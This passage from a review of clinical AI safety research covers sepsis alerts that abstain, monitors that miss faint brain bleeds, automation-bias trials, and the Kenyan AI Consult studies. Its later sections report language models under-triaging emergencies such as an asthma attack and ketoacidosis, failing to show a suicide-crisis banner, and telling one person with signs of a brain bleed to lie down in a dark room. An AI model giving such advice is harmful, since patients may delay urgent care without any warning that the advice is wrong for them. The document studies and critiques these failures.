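Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on records from 515,720 patients at two health systems. It abstained in about 20% of the time windows for patients without sepsis and 8% of those for patients with it. In the intensive care unit of the hospital that had supplied no training data, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about 21 false alarms a day instead of 142. But the share of alarms that were correct was only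 slightly higher, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the neural network. If false alarms had fallen that far and correct alarms had stayed the same, the share would have risen to about two-thirds, so the two measures probably count alarms differently.

COMPOSER gave no alarm for 4–10% of patients with sepsis, depending on the group. In the median group, it abstained for 1.1% of patients with sepsis throughout the period when it should have given a warning. Abstaining does less harm than giving these patients a low score, because staff can see that there is no estimate. A system that abstained when inputs were missing would have prompted someone to look for Mrs Dunne's blood pressure at 15:00.

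Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is not obvious what staff should do when a system abstains. They suggest separating cases with missing data, for which a doctor could order tests, from those that are unusual in other ways. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later addition, in which a language model considers 19 possible conditions, including several that resemble sepsis, when a score falls in an uncertain range. A hospital could also track how often COMPOSER abstains each week, since a rise would suggest that the hospital's patients or data had changed.

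Abstention can't help when a patient's record looks ordinary. Without the cancer clinic's drug records, the system would treat the woman with a fever after chemotherapy as a familiar case and give her a low score.

### Why rare emergencies are the hardest to detect

Suppose five of a hospital's 10,000 patients in a month have an emergency with unusual signs, and the model gives each a risk of 1% when it should give 80%. These five errors lower the average predicted risk by only 0.04 percentage points, far less than it varies from month to month. An input-shift test would miss them too. In the most sensitive of Kore and colleagues' experiments, 200 of the 4,000 images in a batch had to change before the test raised an alarm. At this hospital, a batch of 4,000 patients would contain about two of these emergencies.

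Larger batches would not necessarily solve the problem, because D3M's guarantee of detecting a decline is useful only if disagreement rises by more than twice the main model's usual error rate. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, that means a rise of more than ten percentage points. If a new kind of patient makes up one in 200 admissions, disagreement about every one of them would add at most half a percentage point.

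Methods that check each patient avoid this dilution, but models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. The Stanford product was wrong on about a fifth of the scans. If each submodel were also wrong on a fifth, and their mistakes were unrelated to the product's or to each other's, all five would share one of its mistakes only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). That would be less than one of the product's 592 wrong outputs, but all five shared 138 of them. More submodels would probably help little with these scans, because a barely visible bleed is hard for every network to detect, and a rare type may be missing from all their training data.

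The submodels and the product agreed most on large bleeds, which a radiologist would be unlikely to overlook. A small bleed in someone who takes blood thinners can grow within hours, so a faint mark on the scan may need immediate treatment. If the product and all five submodels miss the bleed, the Stanford scheme puts the scan in its "increased confidence" group, giving the radiologist more reason to trust a wrong result than if there were no monitor.

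## 2023 to 2026: whether clinicians notice wrong outputs

The Stanford monitor leaves the final decision to a radiologist. Much of clinical AI also relies on a trained person to review each output and catch the bad ones. *From authoring to editing*, which discusses software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, points out that this requires reviewers who are good at the task and actually do it. Published studies of such software mostly measure time and workload, so they don't test either condition.

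In principle, clinicians are well placed to catch wrong outputs, because they have information that the system lacks and can get more by examining the patient. Mrs Dunne's nurse knew about the chills, which the sepsis model could not read. A doctor who sees a fever of 38.4 °C can ask about recent chemotherapy, take the blood pressure again or phone the cancer clinic. A patient who consults a chatbot at home has no such reviewer. Review can also work well in practice. *For the record*, a review of voice software in healthcare, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The clinician who reviews such a note usually heard the conversation and can check the note against it.

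### Experiments with wrong advice

A clinician who reads a scan or a risk score has no memory of their own to compare it with. Researchers test whether clinicians notice errors in these cases by giving them deliberately wrong advice.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, an arterial bulge that can burst.

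| Readers' experience | Breast X-rays graded correctly, right suggestion | Breast X-rays graded correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | The same scans, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both studies, but even the most experienced mammography readers were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The mammography study did not compare either result with unaided reading, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions raising the scores in the first column. The aneurysm study did make that comparison, but each of its percentages comes from only 30 readings, so it is weak evidence that wrong suggestions do not affect very experienced readers.

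If clinicians could see why a model gave its answer, they might reject bad advice more often. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial in which Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the records of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked about three possible causes. Without AI, the clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

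The team also trained models to use shortcuts. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and another, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), linked heart failure to being overweight. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, to 61.7%, among clinicians who saw only the model's answer. The other half also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The biased models' maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, but a clinician had to recognise this as a shortcut and then discount the model's answer.

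Training in AI use did not prevent the problem either. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six invented patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice for three patients.

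The doctors given faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. That difference is averaged over six patients, and both groups had the same advice for three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Doctors were free to ignore the advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% consulted it. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

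Messages to patients are a simpler task, but errors got through there too. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to correct the errors adequately. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. Three-quarters of the doctors said they found the drafts safe.

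All of these experiments used invented tasks or stored images, so the clinicians lacked their main advantage, access to the patient. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined real consultations at 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinicians could ask a language model to comment on their notes. Most were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not doctors. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 consultations and found potentially harmful advice in 115. Clinicians seemed to have followed this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, so it reached the final record at least in part in 58% of cases. The follow-up found no patients injured by the advice. The model also reduced a risk in the clinician's own notes in 118 consultations, so on this count it may have done more good than harm, although the two kinds of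 case may differ in severity.

### What makes an error easy to miss

Language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that confident wording increases over-reliance, but found no study that tested this directly. There is better evidence about citations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors working in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The doctors then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites its sources, and could change their own.

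The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases, the doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of CORA's citations supported its answer, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Some doctors may have judged a citation supportive because CORA's answer had already persuaded them.

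Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. Suppose one output in 200 is wrong and each takes a doctor two minutes to check. The doctor will spend about 400 minutes on checks for every error that turns up, and will probably start to check less carefully long before then. Errors were far more common in the experiments, where 22% of the drafts were wrong in the message study, 30% of the suggestions in the main mammography set and half the cases in the faulty-advice group of the Pakistani trial. Doctors who meet that many errors may become suspicious, in which case the experiments understate the problem. But researchers may also choose errors that are more convincing than the usual ones, which would overstate it. The mix of patients can be unrealistic too. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used one woman with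 cancer for every healthy woman, whereas nearly all women who attend screening are healthy.

Thorough checking also takes time that clinicians may not have. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, a doctor who sees 25 patients a day would spend almost two hours editing. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British GPs, 44% of those using such software said they found errors in 10–30% of its notes, and 35% said it made more errors when patients had complex histories. But 16% corrected no more than a tenth of their notes. Respondents could report only the errors they noticed. The Pakistani trial allowed 12.5 minutes per patient, which is probably much longer than a ward doctor spends on one alert, so it doesn't show how doctors would perform under real time pressure.

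### When there is no alert to review

In each of these experiments, the clinician had an output to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that human-factors researchers distinguish *errors of commission*, in which someone follows wrong advice, from *errors of omission*, in which someone overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. Reviewing every alert can prevent errors of commission but not errors of omission.

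In the first section's hospital with 1,000 patients, the alert fired for 125 patients, 30 of whom had sepsis, so staff had to assess about four patients to find each case. The other 20 cases were among the 875 patients without an alert. Staff would have to assess about 44 of these patients to find each case, and no alert would prompt them to start. In practice, they discover a missed case only if a clinician independently suspects sepsis or the patient gets worse. At 15:00, Mrs Dunne's doctor had no alert to accept or reject. If staff expect a warning for every septic patient, they may even be reassured when none appears.

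Omissions in text, such as the missing allergy in a discharge summary, raise the same problem. In the Kenyan clinics, 37 of the 115 harmful outputs left out an important possible diagnosis.

### False alarms and correct advice that staff ignore

Clinicians can also trust a system too little. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using automation, even when it is right. In hospitals this is called *alarm fatigue*, and it makes a more sensitive alert less useful than it seems. Suppose staff respond to the hospital's 125 alerts by treating 24 of the 30 flagged patients with sepsis. The hospital then lowers the threshold, so the alert fires for 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis but also for 360 without it. Sensitivity rises from 60% to 80%, but if alarm fatigue leads staff to act on only half of the correct alerts, they treat 20 patients with sepsis instead of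 24.

Mrs Dunne's doctor dismissed the seventh alert after six false ones. If 24% of alerts are right, six in a row will be false about 19% of the time (0.76⁶), and the next one still has a 24% chance of being right. That is more than enough reason to examine the patient again when the condition can kill within hours.

Distrust can also carry over from one product to another. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a senior radiologist said that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older detection software and might be prejudiced against AI.

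Doctors sometimes fail to benefit from good advice even without false alarms. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors may have ignored correct advice, or they may have asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did.

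The same doctors can trust wrong AI outputs and distrust correct ones. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians ranked the outputs of several AI systems by how far they would rely on them. For one system, they ranked 67 wrong outputs first and 37 correct ones lower. A low rank doesn't prove that they would have ignored the output in a clinic. Still, simply telling doctors to trust AI less would probably reduce the first mistake and increase the second.

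### What override rates can show

Hospitals can easily record how often staff reject an output, called the *override rate*, but this does not show whether the rejected outputs were wrong. Suppose two wards each receive 100 alerts, of which 25 are correct, and each dismisses 75, giving both an override rate of 75%. Staff on the first ward dismiss only the false alerts. Staff on the second are too busy to look and dismiss alerts at random, including about 19 of the 25 correct ones.

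The Kenyan data show the same problem in practice. Clinicians followed most of the model's harmful advice at least in part, although they changed nothing in response to the model in 62% of consultations. Their low rate of use is therefore weak evidence of healthy scepticism. A low rate of use can also have a harmless explanation. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 staff at a New York health system used only 19.4% of AI-drafted messages, but the software wrote a draft for every incoming message, and 80% of those messages received no reply.

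A sudden change in the override rate may mean that the software has a fault or that staff have stopped reading its alerts. To find out which, the hospital has to check what happened to a sample of the patients whose alerts staff dismissed. This check can also mislead, because a doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert may not order the culture that would have confirmed sepsis. The override rate also excludes every case the software missed, because those cases produced no alert to override.

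### Designs that improve checking

*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that clinicians over-rely on AI less when they record their own judgement before seeing its output. Doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered first, but still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. No group saw CORA's answer first, so the study cannot show how many more correct answers doctors would have abandoned in that order. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both led to better diagnoses than conventional resources, but neither showed a clear advantage over the AI alone.

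Recording a judgement first could also help when the software fails to raise an alert. If Mrs Dunne's nurse had entered "possible infection" at 14:00, the software could have warned staff that its score of 22 conflicted with that entry. None of these studies tested this, and it would work only if someone already suspected a problem. The extra step must also be quick enough not to delay treatment for a patient in shock.

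Another approach is to draw clinicians' attention to doubtful outputs. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 doctors with AI training who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which had inserted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other group, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

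This is the most direct evidence here that a design can help doctors cope with wrong advice, but it comes from one small trial, published as a preprint. The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show which one worked. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves, and other language models may detect these more easily than mistakes they would also make. If all three models made the same mistake, the light could be green for a wrong diagnosis, much as the Stanford monitor's five submodels sometimes all missed the same faint bleed.

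Explanations may work better if they make an output easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer takes much less effort than solving the problem alone. Few clinicians can quickly tell from a heat map whether a model has misread an X-ray, but they could have read the note "blood pressure and lactate missing" beside Mrs Dunne's score in a second.

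## 2023 to 2026: language models and judgements of urgency

People who describe their symptoms to a chatbot often want to know whether the problem can wait. OpenAI reported that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health, its consumer health tool, within weeks of its January 2026 launch, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

There are good reasons to expect language models to judge urgency better than earlier systems. The sepsis score could not use Mrs Dunne's chills, but a language model can read the nurse's note. It has also learned from texts that state many medical exceptions, such as the one about normal carbon dioxide in a severe asthma attack. In principle, it doesn't need to have seen a past patient with every combination of features, though it still has to apply the right exception to each patient.

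### A second check in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried both rules and a language model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built decision trees into its record software in 2019–2020. Together with other quality work, these raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But the trees covered only some common conditions and could not handle the variety of patients a clinician there sees in a day.

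Penda's newer tool, AI Consult, sends the notes to OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o each time the clinician finishes a section, such as the history or the diagnosis. The tool then shows a green tick (no concern), a yellow bell (optional advice) or a red alert, which the clinician has to acknowledge before going on. Penda's instructions to the model include examples in which missing vital signs trigger a red alert.

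In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and Korom and colleagues compared the two groups over almost 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which amounts to avoiding one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in about 55%.

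This is good evidence that one general model can give useful advice across a wide mix of patients, but weaker evidence that the patients were better off. The panel saw only the records, which AI Consult also comments on, so a clinician could earn a better rating by writing more without treating anyone differently. The largest improvement, 32%, was in history-taking, where fuller notes would help most. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI also funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the panel.

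Few studies measure what happens to patients. Sautmann and Schwartz (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, note that most evaluations of language models use past cases. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a second Penda study as one of the first randomised trials anywhere to test how generative AI affects patients' outcomes.

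That trial followed patients at 16 clinics for 14 days after their visit. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the true effect could plausibly range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group.

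The trial therefore neither showed nor ruled out a modest benefit. According to Epocrates, a trial in this setting would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a benefit of that size. As in the earlier study, reviewers rated the notes in the AI group more highly. But the trial found no improvement in several specific measures of care, such as correct use of antibiotics or new diagnoses of high blood pressure, although some of these comparisons involved few patients.

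Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home a child who turned out to need a specialist and perhaps surgery.

A silent failure of AI Consult would be a green tick for a patient in danger, which a review of red alerts cannot find. The trial's outcomes would include any resulting harm, but only 17 patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group died or were hospitalised. Those numbers are compatible with anything from a 70% reduction in the odds of such an outcome to a near doubling.

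### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

At Penda, the model receives notes written by a trained clinician who has examined the patient, whereas ChatGPT Health receives whatever the user types. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on 9–11 January 2026, within days of its launch (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as vital signs and blood tests. Each of these 60 vignettes had 16 variants. The variants changed the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care. This gave 960 prompts. Every prompt asked for an explanation, a confidence score and one of four letters:

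- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

The prompt also told the tool to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. Three doctors had set the correct answers using published guidelines. Half the vignettes had one correct letter, and the rest had two acceptable neighbouring letters.

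In cases with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the urgency scale. It was right in 93% of responses for patients who could wait weeks and 77% for patients who needed a doctor within 24–48 hours. For patients who could stay at home, it was right in only 35% of responses and overestimated the urgency in the rest. For emergencies, it was right in 48% of responses and recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours in the other 52%.

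The headline figure of 52% represents 33 of 64 responses. The responses came from four vignettes about two patients, one with an asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The asthma patient accounted for 28 of the 33. Repeating one asthma case 32 times with small changes gives a precise estimate for that case but very little evidence about other emergencies.

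After a referee questioned the small number of emergencies, the team tested four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 of these tests. Adding them to the original 64 would cut the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%, and adding more cases like the asthma attack would raise it again. Both rates depend on which emergencies the team chose to write, so neither is an estimate of how often real users with an emergency get the wrong advice.

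The asthma case is still worrying. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite four inhaler doses and had slightly high carbon dioxide. One ChatGPT Health response correctly described the carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor ventilation, but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and recommended C. The exception that a rule-writer might have forgotten therefore appeared in the output but didn't change the recommendation. A patient would struggle to spot this mistake because most of the explanation is accurate. The confidence score would not have helped either, since it averaged 79% for right answers and 76% for wrong ones.

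Across all the vignettes with a single correct letter, adding measurements raised accuracy from 55% to 78%, mainly by reducing over-triage of patients who could stay at home. It did not clearly make triage safer for the two emergencies, where under-triage was 56% with measurements and 47% without. That difference could be due to chance, but Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that normal values elsewhere in the results may have been falsely reassuring.

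### A relative who says it is nothing

When a friend or relative played down the symptoms, ChatGPT Health departed from its usual answer in 32 of 240 responses (13%), compared with 8 of 240 (3%) when nobody did. In the team's statistical model, the odds of a departure were nearly twelve times as high. The press also reported this finding.

The effect appeared only in the vignettes with two acceptable letters, and almost every answer stayed within the acceptable range. Of the 40 changed answers, 21 moved towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. In the clearer cases that needed a doctor within two days or sooner, under-triage was slightly less common when someone played down the symptoms (15 of 112 responses) than when nobody did (20 of 112). The test shows that a remark with no clinical content can change a borderline judgement, but not that such remarks led the tool to miss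 emergencies.

A separate part of the study gives stronger evidence of brittleness. ChatGPT Health is meant to show a banner with a crisis line when a user describes suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 variants when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when it also included normal test results, which do not measure suicide risk. Further tests with more scenarios found no consistent pattern, and in one of them the banner appeared more often with test results than without. Ten of the 14 vignettes never produced the banner, including five of the six in which the patient had thought of a method. This failure is silent because users have no way of knowing that the banner should have appeared.

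### How much the answer format matters

According to Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company keeps updating the model. Even if it does, the asthma answer may not have changed. Mount Sinai, where the team works, says it plans to test newer versions.

A peer reviewer had already raised the first point, saying that real patients do not write like the prompts, and had suggested letting the tool answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the fixed format because it made the answers easy to compare, and acknowledged it as a limitation. They also argued that tidy, complete vignettes were the best case, so the 52% was probably a lower bound on the real error rate. They had no direct evidence for this because they had not tested any other format.

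A group led from Macquarie University in Sydney tested other formats. The first version of its paper, released in March 2026, attributed the triage failures to the test format rather than the models and argued that natural conversation restored the models' performance. The current version, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, withdraws this as a general claim because a second, larger experiment produced results in the opposite direction.

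The first experiment used 17 new scenarios, which language models had written under a doctor's direction. Five models were right in 64% of responses in the exam-style format and 70% when they answered messages written as a patient might write them. The difference was much larger for one asthma case. When the models had to choose a lettered answer, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when they answered in their own words. Two Claude models recommended it in every run in both formats.

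In the second experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models on the 60 original vignettes in four formats. With the original prompt, 81.8% of answers were acceptable, close to ChatGPT Health's 80.0% on the same vignettes. The share was 80.6% when the models could answer the original wording freely, and 78.7% when they could answer freely and the vignettes were rewritten in a patient's words. It was 84.4% when the models had to give a one-letter answer to the rewritten vignettes. Natural wording therefore did not lower the score by itself, and free answers made little difference with the original wording, but the combination scored lowest.

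The differences were much larger in the four emergency vignettes than in these averages. The table shows how many responses did not send the patient to the emergency department. A range means the two language models judging the free answers disagreed.

| Emergency vignette | ChatGPT Health, original format | Six other models, original format | Six other models, patient's wording, free answer | Six other models, patient's wording, one letter |
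|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The 52% and the 50% arose differently, because ChatGPT Health chose the letter C itself, while the other models wrote a paragraph that the judges converted into a letter. For ketoacidosis without measurements, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges often scored this as C, because the scale has no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "now" and they were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the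 conditions. Every free-text answer scored as under-triage gave same-day advice of this kind and was placed one level below the correct letter.

The judges were also a source of error. When the six models gave free-text answers to the original wording of that ketoacidosis vignette, one judge counted five of the six as under-triage and the other counted one. A hospital that monitors free-text outputs would have the same problem.

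Same-day advice with clear emergency triggers may be safe for someone who follows it. A doctor rated 20 of a sample of 23 free answers as safe, and disagreed with the original study that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department at once. But this was one doctor and a small sample. The advice also works only if the patient reads as far as the conditions, has a meter or admits to not having one, and then seeks care. Someone with ketoacidosis who stops reading at "get seen today" and books an appointment for 17:00 could delay treatment by several hours.

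In the replication, the other six models sent every patient in three of the four vignettes to the emergency department when given the original format, so the format alone cannot explain why ChatGPT Health so often didn't. Part of the gap comes from the variants of each vignette, which the replication did not use. On the four baseline versions it did use, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one. Another possible reason is that ChatGPT Health was running on GPT-5 mini, according to the study log, and most of the models in the replication were larger. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not check this because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region.

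They acknowledge that each format produced a new answer, so a difference between formats could reflect changes in both the advice and the scoring. The measured rate clearly depends heavily on the format, but it is not clear how much of each failure is due to the model. The answers were also single replies, whereas a real patient could have responded. In 60% of the free answers, the advice depended on something the model had not been told, and 37% included a question for the patient.

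GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy with free-text messages rose from 74% to 90% when the team added an instruction to consider how serious a condition might be separately from how soon someone needs to see the patient. The 90% comes from a single run, but it suggests that the same model can judge urgency quite differently depending on instructions that a user never sees.

### Details that should not matter

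Other researchers have changed parts of a question that should not affect the answer. Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) added typing errors, extra spaces and more hesitant or colourful wording to patients' messages, and found that language models became more likely to advise patients to manage their condition at home. Bedi and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the right answer with "none of the other answers". Accuracy fell, which suggests the models had partly relied on recognising familiar answers. But the altered questions are also harder for people, who can reach the new answer only by ruling out all the others. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite another test in which distracting clinical details and disruptive behaviour by patients lowered diagnostic accuracy by 21% on average.

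Developers have since replaced the models in the two 2025 studies, so the size of those effects may no longer apply. The problem persisted in early 2026, at least in one newer model. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two newer models all 16 variants of the symptoms-only asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus recommended it for only seven of the 16 asthma variants and nine of the 16 ketoacidosis ones, and its answers varied most when someone had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had not shown that effect in clear emergencies, so a relative's reassurance may affect some models and not others.

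Irrelevant details can be hard to identify. A doctor compared the 60 rewritten vignettes with the originals and found that eight had changed the content or the urgency, although the instructions had forbidden adding or removing any fact. Two had weakened the link in time between the symptoms and the test results, and one had moved the story from the patient to a relative. A model that responds to such changes may be reacting sensibly to information the researchers did not mean to alter.

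The newest models in these triage tests date from early 2026, and their makers have already released successors. Better models may well triage the asthma case correctly. They could still fail when a patient leaves out the important fact, and tests with complete vignettes are least able to detect that problem.

### What gets lost in conversation

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested people and models together. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

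The models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56% when given the full scenario directly. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 35% of cases and chose the right action in less than 45%. These users did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at identifying the condition. Both groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

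During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of cases instead of 95%, often because the participant had not told them enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. In seven of these, the participant supplied more later, sometimes because the model asked.

The second loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. About half of the conversations that mentioned one led to a final answer that included one. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and about a third of these were right. Participants then had to choose among them, and 39% of the conditions in their final answers were right, hardly better than picking at random.

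Some failures came from the models. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the signs of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Each reply would have looked reasonable to the participant who received it, and neither could see the other's reply.

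These were 2024 models, and the participants were not ill. A person in real pain might describe it better than someone working from a page of text, or might be too frightened to describe it well. Newer models may also ask more questions. Even so, better medical knowledge would not necessarily close the gap, because these models already had most of the knowledge they needed. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, points out that learning to diagnose from an incomplete and disorganised story is central to a clinician's training.

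The woman with a fever ten days after chemotherapy shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 women in her position ask a chatbot about a temperature of 38.4 °C, and the model gives the right advice whenever it knows about the chemotherapy, and only then. If 50 of them mention the treatment and the model asks half of the others about it, 75 are told to go to hospital at once. If four in five of those go, 60 get there in time. The other 25 get advice meant for a healthy person with a virus, and nothing in the reply warns them that it is wrong for them. The model would still score 100% on a test that included the chemotherapy in every prompt.

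Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend tests with several turns, in which researchers write the patient's answers in advance. Such a test would show whether a model asks about chemotherapy, but not whether the woman would mention it unprompted or go to hospital when told to. Bean and colleagues tried a similar shortcut by having language models play the patients. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57% of the time, much more often than the real participants did, and how well they did on a scenario was only weakly related to how well people did on it.

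## 2024 to 2026: monitoring in hospitals and the rules that govern it

Simulated patients are a poor guide to how people use a language model. A hospital that runs a language model inside its own record system can study real use, because it can log every question and answer. Stanford Health Care in California does this as part of a monitoring programme that covers both older predictive models and language models.

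### Stanford's programme

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) divides monitoring into three parts. System integrity covers whether the software runs without errors and whether changes in the hospital's other computer systems have affected it. Performance covers whether the outputs are still accurate, and impact covers whether clinicians and patients benefit. Each system's monitoring plan lists the metrics, their review dates, who must act if they change and what that person should do.

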